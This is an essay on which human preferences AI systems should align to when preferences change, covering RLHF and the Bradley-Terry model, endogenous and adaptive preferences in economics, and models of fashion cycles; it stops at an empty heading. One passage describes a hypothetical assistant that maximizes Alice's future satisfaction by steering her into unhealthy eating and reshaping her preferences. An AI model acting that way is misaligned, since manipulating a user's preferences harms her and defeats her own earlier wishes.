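# Which preferences AI should align to when preferences are endogenous and cyclical

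## Preferences as the target of AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. It has a technical part, making a system reliably pursue a chosen aim, and a normative part, choosing that aim. Gabriel (2020) drew this division in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* and argued that the two parts depend on each other. In practice, most researchers have chosen people's preferences as the aim. They ask people which of two outputs is better, or record what people click and buy, then train the system to produce more of what people favoured.

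Aligning AI to preferences is simplest when those preferences are stable, but they often change. A preference is endogenous when people use it to judge the same choices, institutions or systems that helped shape it. For example, a streaming service's recommendations might shape someone's taste in music, and that person's clicks might then count as proof that the recommendations are good. Other preferences change in cycles, as fashions in clothing do. A system trained on such preferences has a changing target, and the system itself may cause some of the change.

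*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common the preference-based approach is. It reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, 87% used some form of utility maximization, and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The sample is skewed towards this result because it consists of papers that cite four founding works, at least three of which are about training from human preferences or feedback. Smart and colleagues also coded 53% of the papers as treating values as static, but this figure is less reliable because annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, compared with about 86% on the question about preferences.

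### Preference, utility and reward

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, at a given time and in given circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes a preference from the claim that one thing is simply better than another, since a preference belongs to somebody. It also distinguishes a preference from a judgement that something is good, since a preference compares two things. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without any reference to the mind. Most economists did not go that far, but inferring preferences from behaviour became standard. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses, clicks or rates.

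A utility function gives each option a number *u* such that *u*(A) is larger than *u*(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. In the basic version only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 300, 2 and 1. A ranking can have such a function only if it is complete and transitive. Complete means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitive means that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

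Real people break both conditions. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow. The textbook violation of transitivity is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each exchange she likes. She walks into a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. She now has the stamp she came with and is 30 cents poorer. No utility function can represent her preferences, since *u*(A) would have to be larger than itself.

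The collector's ranking is cyclical at a single moment, so she has no consistent ranking for anyone to serve at that point. A taste can also cycle over time, as when a liking for wide trousers fades and returns ten years later. In that case, the person's ranking can still be consistent on every day of those ten years.

A reward function is the counterpart of utility in machine learning: a rule that gives a number to each action or outcome, which developers train an AI system to make large. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step *t* the system is in some state *s*, takes an action *a* and lands in a new state, and the reward function *R* scores the step. The developers look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total as large as possible:

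$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, and the same *R* scores every step. Unless the designers include the date or the person's frame of mind in the state, an action that earns 5 points in a given situation today earns 5 points in that situation next year.

### Learning from pairwise comparisons

Nobody can write down a reward function for "a good answer to any question", but people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons. Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model, an AI system that produces text, to answer questions in a conversational format. Next, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and fit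 a reward model to these preferences. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single score for a piece of text. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on worked examples and on mathematics and programming problems whose results a computer can check. Some use AI systems instead of people to make the comparisons, and some skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Learning from preferences still matters most where there is no correct answer to check against, especially for style and manner.

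The step from comparisons to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer *i* has a hidden score $r_i$ and that the probability of a judge preferring answer *i* to answer *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B in 75 comparisons out of 100, and prefer B to C by the same margin. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, and the formula gives a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. Scores of 2.20 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C then fit the data. These scores also predict that judges would prefer A to C 90% of the time, or with odds of 9 to 1, although nobody has compared the two.

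Developers find the scores by training the reward model to minimize the average penalty across the recorded comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is $-\ln P$, where *P* is the probability that the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.29 if the judge picks A over B and 1.39 if the judge picks B over A.

The 90% prediction is useful, but it assumes a single ranking. The scores lie on one line, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. If judges preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores could reproduce all the results.

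The scores also don't record when a preference was expressed. A user might prefer detailed answers to short ones three times out of four in January, and short ones to detailed ones three times out of four in July. If the developers pool equal numbers of comparisons from both months, each kind of answer wins half the time, so both get the same score. The reward model then represents the user as indifferent between detailed and short answers, although the user wasn't indifferent in either month.

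Lambert traces the mismatch to the history of the method. Reinforcement learning developed around control problems and games, in which a given action in a given state returns a fixed reward, while human preferences "constantly drift". A judge's standards can shift within one working day while labelling a long series of examples, which the training procedure treats as independent. Lambert nonetheless calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that often works well. That seems right for judging which of two summaries is clearer, since a person's answer probably changes little from month to month. The approximation looks much worse for an assistant that helps one person for years.

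### Alice and her assistant

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

A static reward function has to give "order the burger" one number. If the developers learned it from Alice in the first week, the number is low and the assistant refuses. If they learned it from her latest request, the number is high and the assistant places the order. An average of the two might have the assistant order a smaller burger, which Alice never asked for. The case is hard because her first request was *about* her second. She expected to weaken and tried to bind herself in advance, and a rule that the newest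 instruction always wins would prevent her from doing so. But a rule that the earlier instruction wins would let a past Alice overrule a present one who may have recovered or reconsidered.

Carroll and colleagues then suppose that the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The best policy under this objective is to ignore her original wish and support a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did. When she made her original request, she might have been horrified by this outcome and called it manipulation. Her later ratings will not reflect that objection, because the assistant has helped change the preferences on which she bases them.

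Choosing between Alice at different times resembles choosing between different people who disagree, a familiar problem in voting and economics, except that here the system can change what one of the parties wants. Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP), a decision problem in which the person's reward function can change, including through the AI's actions. Including Alice's state of mind in the description of the situation would let a system track these changes, but they point out that it would not settle which Alice's evaluation should count.

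### Three candidate targets

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that people pursue as means to an outcome, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or achievement. "What Alice wants" therefore has several answers even at one moment. She may crave a burger, plan to lower her blood pressure, think of herself as someone who keeps promises, and care about being around for her family. On the paper's account, all four layers change over a lifetime, though values are comparatively persistent.

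Three candidates for the target of alignment are Alice's revealed preferences, her reflective preferences and her underlying values. Revealed preferences appeal because what she orders, clicks and rates can be observed, and economists have long experience with such data. Reflective preferences are those she would hold after informed and careful thought under stated conditions. They appeal because they are meant to exclude errors caused by missing information and poor reasoning. Underlying values are lasting aims, such as belonging or distinction, that changing tastes serve. They appeal because, according to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), values are supposed to be what people really care about, while preferences depend on how they currently understand their options.

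The candidates probably agree for most requests, but they may differ in Alice's case. Her revealed preference on the second occasion is for fast food. What she would want on reflection depends on facts about her health and on how the reflection goes. Her underlying values might favour the salad or, if her friends are all at the burger place, the burger.

### The case against preferences as such

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong target for alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "preferentist" for views on which preferences adequately represent human values, rationality consists in satisfying preferences as far as possible, and an aligned system is one that satisfies the preferences of one or more people. Its central objection is that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and from richer concepts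 such as health, honesty or beauty. A bare ranking of A over B leaves out those reasons, so a system that has only the ranking will often extend it to new situations in ways the person would not endorse. Preferences also change, and they depend on other people and on social norms. When a person's preferences conflict across time, "satisfy her preferences" does not specify a single course of action.

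Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for bounded tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort and a reward function can capture the trade. They propose aligning systems with a broader reach to normative standards that fit each system's social role and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits uncertainty about what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, respects the user's values while allowing those values to change, and refuses to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because the people who compare answers mostly judge them against criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than reporting what they would want for themselves.

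*Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, objects to the content of preferences. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences frequently drive societies towards dysfunction, so developers should not align AI to an aggregate of them.

The proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues may not get far from the original difficulty. They grant that an assistant built to their standard still has to learn what each user prefers. When Alice asks for the burger, a good assistant would respect her values without manipulating her or holding her back from changing. To do that, it needs some view on whether her first request or her second is the better guide to those values.

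## Preferences shaped by what people have, do and see

A woman who drank tea for years and now drinks coffee has changed her preference only if, at the same prices and with the same information, she now ranks coffee above tea and keeps doing so. If tea has doubled in price, she may be saving money. If she has read that coffee is good for the liver, her beliefs have changed while her wish to stay healthy is the same. And if she always picked coffee about four days in ten, an observer may have seen a chance run of coffee days.

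Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, makes similar distinctions. He defines preferences as reasons for behaviour, including habits, values and addictions, that together with a person's beliefs and abilities account for what she does in a given situation. Someone may take aspirin because she dislikes pain and believes the pill will relieve it, but only the dislike is a preference. To separate preferences from incentives, Bowles asks whether an institution's effect on behaviour carries over into situations outside it. If a woman's office serves only coffee, drinking it there doesn't reveal her tastes, but ordering it on holiday does if the café sells coffee and another drink at the same price.

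A little notation makes this exact. Let *x* stand for what a person has or does, and *q* for her tastes, meaning whatever fixes her ranking of all the options at a given moment. Her preferences are endogenous if the change in *q* over time depends on *x*:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = f(x, q)$$

The economist C. C. von Weizsäcker (2013) uses this form in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*. If *x* stays the same for long enough, her tastes *q* settle at a value ρ(*x*), which he calls the preferences induced by *x*. A price change affects *x* first, and changes *q* only if the new *x* lasts long enough. Some economists hold that *q* never really changes and that prices, skills and information explain every apparent change.

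### How experience changes tastes

Habit is the channel that economists have modelled most. In a two-good example from von Weizsäcker, let *z* be the amount of coffee a person drinks relative to tea, *p* the price of coffee relative to tea, and *w* a running average of her past *z*, in which recent consumption counts most. With one convenient choice of his parameters, her demand is

$$z = \sqrt{w/p}$$

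At equal prices she drinks equal amounts, so *z*, *w* and *p* are all 1. Then the price of coffee halves. At first *z* rises to 1.41, which is an ordinary response to a lower price. As she gets used to coffee, *w* rises too, until *z* settles at 2. If the old price then returns, *z* at first falls only to 1.41, although prices and information are the same as at the start. It stays above 1 because of her habit. In this model the habit fades as she drinks less coffee, but habits can outlast their cause for a long time. Von Weizsäcker notes that the Prussian kings had to work hard to make their subjects eat potatoes, but once the subjects were used to potatoes, they preferred them to other staples.

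People also adapt their preferences to what they cannot get. The social theorist Jon Elster called this "sour grapes", after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) describes it as a tendency to discount things one cannot obtain anyway. Elster was criticizing the kind of utilitarianism that judges a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone fences off the grapes, but his lack of desire can hardly justify the fence when it comes from being unable to have them. The same worry arises for people who grew up with few options. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences about work, care or obedience at face value where unequal power has shaped them.

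Other tastes come from company. Bowles compares this process to acquiring an accent, and cites the linguist William Labov, who concluded from a study of Philadelphia that people get their basic speech from friends and competitors, not from schoolteachers or radio announcers. In Bowles's model, every member of a population has one of two traits, X or Y, such as wanting or not wanting a drink with dinner. A trait spreads faster if it benefits the people who have it, and also if it is already common, since people copy the majority. The share *s* of people with X holds steady when the two forces balance:

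$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma\,(s-k)}{1-\alpha} = \pi_Y - \pi_X$$

Here α is the weight of conformity relative to benefit, σ is the strength of the pull towards the majority, *k* is the share at which that pull favours neither trait, and π is the average benefit from each trait. If α and *k* are both one half, σ is 1, and 80% of people have trait X, the left side is 0.3, so X can remain at that share even though Y would benefit those people by 0.3 more. This balance is stable only if X's disadvantage grows faster than the pull of conformity as X spreads. The popularity of a taste is therefore weak evidence that it benefits the people who have it.

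Bowles reports that Robert Edgerton compared herding and farming peoples and found that herders valued independence more than farmers did. Farmers in mainly herding tribes also valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes, which suggests that people's values depend on their neighbours as well as their own work.

Choosing can also change preferences. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people valued an option more after picking it and valued the rejected option less. Psychologists first explained this by dissonance reduction, in which people adjust what they think because they dislike a clash between their thoughts and their actions. Bowles repeats an example from Leon Festinger, who proposed the idea. A factory worker promoted to foreman starts giving orders, which clashes with the opinions he held as a worker, and he soon comes to share the other foremen's opinions.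 Later research found that choosing changes preferences most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, so people may partly be learning what they like by choosing.

Noise in ratings can look like this effect. Suppose someone gives two records the same rating but likes one of them slightly more. She will tend to choose that record and to rate it higher later, even though her tastes haven't changed.

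Finally, the question itself can produce the preference. Kanwal and Tran cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the probabilities are identical. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and the order of survey questions affects their answers.

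These results fit Bowles's test poorly, because people haven't acquired a lasting taste if the effect disappears when the wording changes. A better reading is that they had no settled ranking to report. Bowles suggests that a choice made under one framing could become a habit that outlasts the framing, but he writes that he knows of no evidence for this.

### Markets, money and work

Bowles writes mainly about the effect of whole institutions, above all markets. He describes five ways they might shape preferences: they frame choices, reward some motives more than others, affect which social norms survive, set the tasks people spend their days on, and change how children and newcomers learn a culture.

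The evidence on framing comes largely from laboratory games. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had one player propose how to share $10 with another. Proposers offered significantly less when they had earned their role through a trivia quiz and the experimenters called the situation an exchange than when they got the role by chance and were simply told to divide the money. Bowles thinks that market-like settings bring out selfish responses that people already have, alongside generous ones, rather than making people selfish. Carpenter (2005) later went further in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, reporting another experiment in which competition encouraged opportunistic behaviour and the market institution itself also reduced participants' concern for others.

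Paying people to do something may weaken their other motives for doing it. In a field experiment by William Upton with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, an offer of money made people with a record of donating substantially less likely to give blood. It had a positive but statistically insignificant effect on people with little prior motivation. Later evidence on incentives is mixed. *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences*, by Sethi, gives the example of COVID-19 vaccination. Modest cash payments raised vaccination rates in Sweden, but a randomized trial in the United States found negative effects among people who were hesitant about the vaccine. Even when an offer of money deters donors, it may not have changed their preferences, because they might donate again once the offer ends.

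An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer comes closer to meeting Bowles's test, because it measured behaviour after the institution had gone. Groups of five played a game where each player could contribute to a common pool. Under the standard rules, contributing helped the group but cost the individual. Under modified rules, contributing was also the best move for a selfish player. After eight rounds, every group played seven more under the standard rules. Among the groups that could talk before each round, players who had started under the modified rules contributed significantly less in these later rounds, and in questionnaires they reported giving less thought to fairness. They seem to have become less practised at fairness because the modified rules had made it unnecessary.

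The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns jobs. Melvin Kohn and colleagues surveyed male employees in Japan, the United States and Poland, and found that men who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in raising children and in their leisure. Because independent people may look for independent jobs, Kohn's team used data that followed the same people over time. They found effects in both directions, with a robust effect of the job on the person. Robert Karasek found that Swedish workers whose jobs became more passive between 1968 and 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs, also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

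Bowles admits that the evidence for most of his five effects would not convince a confirmed sceptic. That seems right for claims about markets in general, since nobody can randomly assign whole societies to different economic systems. The job studies are harder to dismiss, because the effects of people's jobs showed up at home and in politics.

### Measuring with a rod that changes length

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. Von Weizsäcker writes that if the policy also changes those preferences, judging it this way is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

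Suppose a town can build around trams or around cars, and after twenty years with either, most residents would prefer the one they have. A survey taken then would favor whichever policy the town had chosen. Comparing levels of satisfaction doesn't help much to rank the policies either. If 80% of residents are satisfied in one version of the town and 70% in the other, the two groups have answered by different standards, and a policy can get the higher score by lowering people's expectations.

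Bowles concludes from this that how people acquire their preferences is a matter of public concern, because one person's preferences affect other people in ways that no contract covers. A taste for smoking harms others, for example, and a norm of generosity benefits them. He sees no reason to expect cultural learning to produce good results by itself, since norms of blood revenge lasted a long time although they harmed the people who followed them. He wants economists to widen the idea of market failure to include such cases. But he concedes that this welfare economics would have to deal with the liberal reluctance to rank some people's ends above others', and he doesn't propose another standard for measuring welfare. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) raises the same difficulty for AI systems, which could become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create.

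### Approved steps that lead in a circle

Von Weizsäcker avoids the problem by evaluating changes one step at a time. At each step, the person judges the change by the tastes she has then, so nobody has to compare two sets of tastes directly. But her approval shows progress only if a series of approved steps can never bring her back to where she began.

A simple model shows when this condition holds. Let *v*(*x*) be the worth of an option to a person, leaving aside whether she has it already, and let *b* be a bonus that she gives to whatever she has now. She switches from *x* to *y* only if

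$$v(y) > v(x) + b$$

Suppose *b* is positive, so she is attached to what she has. If she makes *n* switches in a row, from $x_0$ to $x_n$, adding up the inequalities gives

$$v(x_n) > v(x_0) + nb$$

In a loop, $x_n$ and $x_0$ would be the same option, so 0 would have to be larger than *nb*, which is impossible even if *b* is zero (the case of fixed tastes). The number of switches is also limited. If she starts with an option worth 60, the bonus is 10 and no option is worth more than 100, she can switch at most three times.

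However, attachment can hide which option is better. If the tram town is worth 80, the car town is worth 75 and the bonus is 10, residents of each town will refuse to swap it for the other. The tram town is better by their own *v*, but an observer who sees only the refusals can't tell.

Now suppose *b* is negative, so the person has a taste for novelty. She values one phone at $100 and another at $98, *b* is −$5, and each swap costs $2. When she has the first phone, keeping it is worth 100 − 5 = $95 to her and swapping is worth 98 − 2 = $96, so she swaps. When she has the second, keeping it is worth $93 and swapping is worth $98, so she swaps back. After ten swaps she has the phone she started with and is $20 poorer, though she approved every swap. A person can keep swapping between two options forever whenever her taste for novelty is larger than the difference in their values plus the cost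 of a swap.

The stamp collector in the previous section also paid to end up where she started, but her preferences were cyclical at a single moment. The phone buyer's ranking is consistent at every moment and changes after each swap. It's less clear that the phone buyer has wasted her money, since people happily pay to alternate between two holiday resorts. But nobody can use her approval to tell which phone is better for her, because she approved the swap in both directions.

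### Von Weizsäcker's theorems

The switching model assumes a single *v* that stays fixed while choices change. Von Weizsäcker wanted a result without that assumption. He first published on the question in 1971 and later wrote a book about it, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024). In his basic model, one person chooses among baskets containing various amounts of different goods, and her tastes depend only on her own past consumption.

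Von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive if, for any two baskets *x* and *y*, a person who prefers *y* to *x* with the tastes that *x* induces also prefers *y* to *x* with the tastes that *y* induces. The same must hold for "prefers or is indifferent". For example, if someone with adaptive preferences lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris once she has moved there and got used to it. Fixed tastes are a special case. Elster describes related behaviour but treats it as a reason to distrust people's preferences, whereas von Weizsäcker treats it as what makes them usable.

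An improving sequence is a finite list of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the one before it, judging by the tastes that the earlier basket induced. Adaptive preferences alone don't prevent such a sequence from going in a circle. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three baskets:

| Tastes induced by | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

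Each row is a consistent ranking, and the preferences are adaptive. For example, she prefers B to A when she has A, and she still does when she has B. Yet she will approve moving from A to B, then to C, and then back to A.

To exclude such cases, he adds assumptions. His first theorem concerns what he calls the class-room model, in which tastes lag exactly one period behind consumption. In that model, if preferences are adaptive, no improving sequence is circular, provided that:

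- Preferences are continuous, so a strict preference survives small enough changes in the baskets and in the tastes.
- The person always prefers a basket with more of every good.
- Preferences are regular. With two goods, take two different sets of tastes and draw, for each, the indifference curve through the same basket (the line of baskets that the person likes equally well). The two curves must either coincide or meet only at that basket.
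- With more than two goods, regularity holds in every two-dimensional slice of the space of baskets. In addition, if *x*, *y*, *z* is an improving sequence, some mixture of *x* and *z* can take the place of *y*.

The second theorem is a converse of the first. It keeps the class-room model, continuity and the preference for more. It also assumes that no improving sequence is circular, and that under a constant budget a person's purchases settle in the long run on the same basket whatever tastes she began with. Her preferences are then adaptive, and there is a fixed function *V* such that *V*(*y*) is larger than *V*(*x*) exactly when some improving sequence leads from *x* to *y*. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) combines the two theorems into the result that improving sequences are free of cycles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

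In the 2005 version, von Weizsäcker defined adaptive preferences as those without circular improvement, so he assumed the absence of loops and derived the existence of *V*. For continuous time, which he regards as the realistic case, the 2013 proof that adaptive preferences exclude loops also requires that a person's utility never fall as her tastes adjust to constant consumption. He had not managed to show that the class-room assumptions were enough without this condition.

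The full proofs are long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for the case in which satisfaction can be measured numerically and compared across tastes. Suppose that any basket gives a person the most satisfaction once her tastes have adjusted to it. An improving step then raises her satisfaction, and it can't fall as her tastes adjust to the new basket. Each step therefore leaves her more satisfied than before, so she can't return to the start. The switching model with a positive *b* works in the same way.

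*V* can also settle cases like the two towns, as long as people resist small changes much less than large ones. Suppose the possible towns range from 0 (all cars) to 1 (all trams), worth rises evenly by 0.5 from 0 to 1, and residents deduct *d*² from the worth of any change of size *d*. They will reject a jump from 0 to 1, since it gains 0.5 and they deduct 1. But if the council moves a tenth of the way at a time and lets people get used to each stage, every step gains 0.05 and they deduct only 0.01, so they approve all ten. They approve no step of any size back toward cars. The tram town is therefore better by von Weizsäcker's standard, even though residents of the car town would vote against switching to it in one step.

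### Objections to ranking by improvement

This standard depends on one value judgement, which von Weizsäcker calls the Improvement Axiom. The axiom is that people prefer an improving sequence to staying at its starting point, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. He considers this a weak assumption.

In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg accepts that adaptive preferences capture something real, since most people put extra value on what they already have. But he objects that alcohol and tobacco habits also fit the definition very well, and it is much less plausible that people would choose the path into such a habit. The same objection applies to Alice, whose assistant soothes her into a routine of unhealthy eating. She could approve each small step by the tastes she has at the time, and her tastes would then adapt to it.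 The path never loops, so *V* ranks its end above its beginning. The absence of loops shows that her approvals are consistent with each other, but they can be consistent even as she becomes worse off.

Vanberg also objects to ranking single options on the basis of sequences. A person may be willing to go from *x* to *z* by way of *y* and still think, at the start, that *z* is worse than *x*. Calling *z* better overrules her, and someone who trusted *V* could then justify forcing her straight from *x* to *z*, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano. That fits badly with von Weizsäcker's own account of liberty, in which a choice is legitimate simply because the person made it. Vanberg argues that if the aim is to respect choices, economists don't need a single correct ranking, so it hardly matters whether preferences are adaptive. This seems a good reply for someone who can leave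 people alone, but it helps less with the town council, which has to build something and will change tastes whatever it decides.

The theorems also apply more narrowly than "if and only if" suggests. Continuity excludes options that come only as separate alternatives, like the three baskets above, and von Weizsäcker reports that he could not simply extend his 2005 theorem to goods that come in whole numbers. Many important choices, such as a career or a religion, seem more like these separate alternatives than like amounts of coffee. He also grants that if long-run demand depends on a person's initial tastes, she will very likely end up with the best nearby basket rather than the best one overall.

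Whether preferences are in fact adaptive is a separate dispute. Von Weizsäcker argues that they must mostly be adaptive, because otherwise behaviour would be unpredictable and institutions unstable. Vanberg answers that much of human conduct is unpredictable, that institutions change constantly, and that "adaptive" and "anti-adaptive" are not the only possibilities. For example, one person might be attached to familiar food but bored by familiar clothes.

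Von Weizsäcker accounts for the ordinary taste for variety by choosing a longer unit of time. Someone who has eaten meat for several days wants fish, but if the unit is long enough to contain the whole alternation, her average diet can still show stable or adaptive preferences. This works for meals, but a style of trousers that comes back after ten or twenty years would need a unit so long that the wearer might live through only three or four of them. Clothing also fits poorly with his basic assumption that tastes depend only on a person's own past consumption. *A model of fashion* (Di Giovinazzo and Naimzada, 2015) makes tastes depend on what other people have consumed as well.

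## How fashion cycles arise

Most theories of fashion start from an essay that the German sociologist Georg Simmel published in 1904. Simmel argued that fashion requires people to want both to dress like others and to dress differently from them. People who only wanted to belong would settle on one style and keep it, and no style would spread far enough to become a fashion if everyone only wanted to differ. In his account, the lower classes copy the upper classes to belong, and the upper classes then switch to a new style to differ.

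However, people might also find a compromise between the two wishes, and then nothing would change. Golman, Jain and Saraf (2019), in *Hipsters and the Cool*, worked out when this happens. In their model each person chooses a whole number, such as a shade of coat on a scale from 0 to 199. She wants to be close to the average of the people she sees but identical to none of them:

$$u = -(x - \bar{x})^2 - \lambda n$$

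Here *x* is her shade, $\bar{x}$ is the average shade of the people she sees, *n* is the number of them who wear exactly her shade, and λ is how much she minds each match.

Golman and colleagues proved that if everyone sees everyone else, people who switch only when it makes them better off always reach a state where nobody wants to switch. But suppose that Ann watches only Bea, Bea watches only Cara, Cara watches only Ann, and λ is 1.5. Matching the woman she watches lowers each one's utility by 1.5, and being one shade away lowers it by 1, so each wants to be exactly one shade away. If all three managed this, going from Ann to Bea to Cara and back to Ann would take three steps of one shade, up or down. Three such steps can't lead back to the starting shade, so at least one of the women always wants to switch.

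The same thing happened in larger groups. In simulations of 100 networks, each with 100 people who watched at most five others, 99.9% of runs were still changing after 30,000 steps. When every link was two-way, 98.7% of runs settled down. One-way links matter because a person, such as a celebrity, can upset the people who watch her without noticing them. Simmel's two wishes therefore aren't enough by themselves to keep fashions changing, at least when everyone has both to the same degree.

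### Conformists and Nonconformists

Kiminori Matsuyama's *Custom versus Fashion* (1992) divides people into two groups. Conformists, a share θ of the population, want to match whoever they meet, and Nonconformists want to differ. Everyone wears Blue or Red, and people meet in random pairs. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how often the two groups meet. At β = 0.5, type doesn't affect who meets whom, and at higher values people meet the other type more often. A recommendation system can change β by changing who sees whom.

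Two ratios describe a person's company. For every Conformist that a Conformist meets, she meets *m* Nonconformists. For every Nonconformist that a Nonconformist meets, he meets *m*\* Conformists:

$$m = \frac{\beta(1-\theta)}{(1-\beta)\theta} \qquad m^* = \frac{\beta\theta}{(1-\beta)(1-\theta)}$$

People can't change colour whenever they like. Each person gets a chance to switch at random moments, at an average rate α, and then picks the colour that suits the current situation, without trying to predict what others will do next. Let *c* be the share of Conformists in Blue and *n* the share of Nonconformists in Blue. A Conformist chooses Blue if more than half of the people she meets wear it:

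$$\frac{c + mn}{1+m} > \frac{1}{2}$$

A Nonconformist chooses Blue if fewer than half of the people he meets wear it:

$$\frac{m^*c + n}{1+m^*} < \frac{1}{2}$$

If β is below one half, Conformists keep enough of their own company to settle on one colour for good. If β is above one half, the outcome depends on the two ratios:

| Regime | Condition | Range of θ if β = 0.8 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
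| Custom | *m* below 1 | Above 0.8 | All Conformists wear one colour and all Nonconformists wear the other |
| Cycle | *m* and *m*\* both above 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Both groups keep switching |
| No pattern | *m*\* below 1 | Below 0.2 | Each group splits evenly between the colours |

Under custom, the colour the Conformists wear depends on history. A cycle arises only if each group pays more attention to the other than to itself. The Nonconformists then keep changing colour to differ from the Conformists, who keep changing to match them.

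Suppose that θ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so *m* is 2.67 and *m*\* is 6. Unless the population starts exactly balanced, it ends up repeating the following sequence:

| Time, in units of 1/α | Conformists in Blue | Nonconformists in Blue | Everyone in Blue | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 61% | 53% | Nonconformists start choosing Red, while Conformists still choose Blue |
| 0.29 | 61% | 46% | 55% | Conformists start choosing Red too |
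| 0.45 | 52% | 39% | 47% | Nonconformists start choosing Blue, while Conformists still choose Red |
| 0.74 | 39% | 54% | 45% | Conformists start choosing Blue too |
| 0.90 | 48% | 61% | 53% | The cycle begins again |

Each group's Blue share swings between about 39% and 61%. The groups peak at different times, so their swings partly cancel, and the whole population's share moves only between 45% and 55%. A full cycle lasts about 0.90 divided by the switching rate. That is eleven months if people reconsider their colour once a year on average, and four and a half years if they reconsider once every five years.

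People's types don't change in this model. Throughout the cycle, a Conformist wants to match the people she meets. Her ranking of Blue and Red reverses because those people change what they wear.

The colours people wear are a poor guide to what they want at the time. Blue is most popular at time 0.29, when 55% of people wear it. Just before then, every Conformist prefers Blue, and just after, nobody does. The 55% still wear Blue only because they haven't yet had a chance to switch.

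The rhythm is probably regular partly because there are only two types and two colours. In *Chunky Shoes*, Fearon (1998) lets people differ by degree. Each person has an ideal share of the population wearing the same style as her, such as 10% or 60%, and chooses the style whose share is closest to it. The people who most want to stand out adopt a new style first. As it spreads, it attracts people with larger ideal shares. Fearon's example is thick-heeled shoes, which made a woman stand out in the early 1990s and were almost obligatory on many American campuses by 1998.

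In this version a new style can spread, but it can't replace the most popular one. Old and new styles traded places only after Fearon added random personal tastes for particular styles, and even then most of the switching was among the minority who want to stand out. He also found, in examples with two and three styles, that free choice leaves both extreme nonconformists and extreme conformists dissatisfied. Both groups want the nonconformists' style to stay rare, the conformists because they would like everyone else to dress normally, but people in between adopt it too.

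### A designer who sells status

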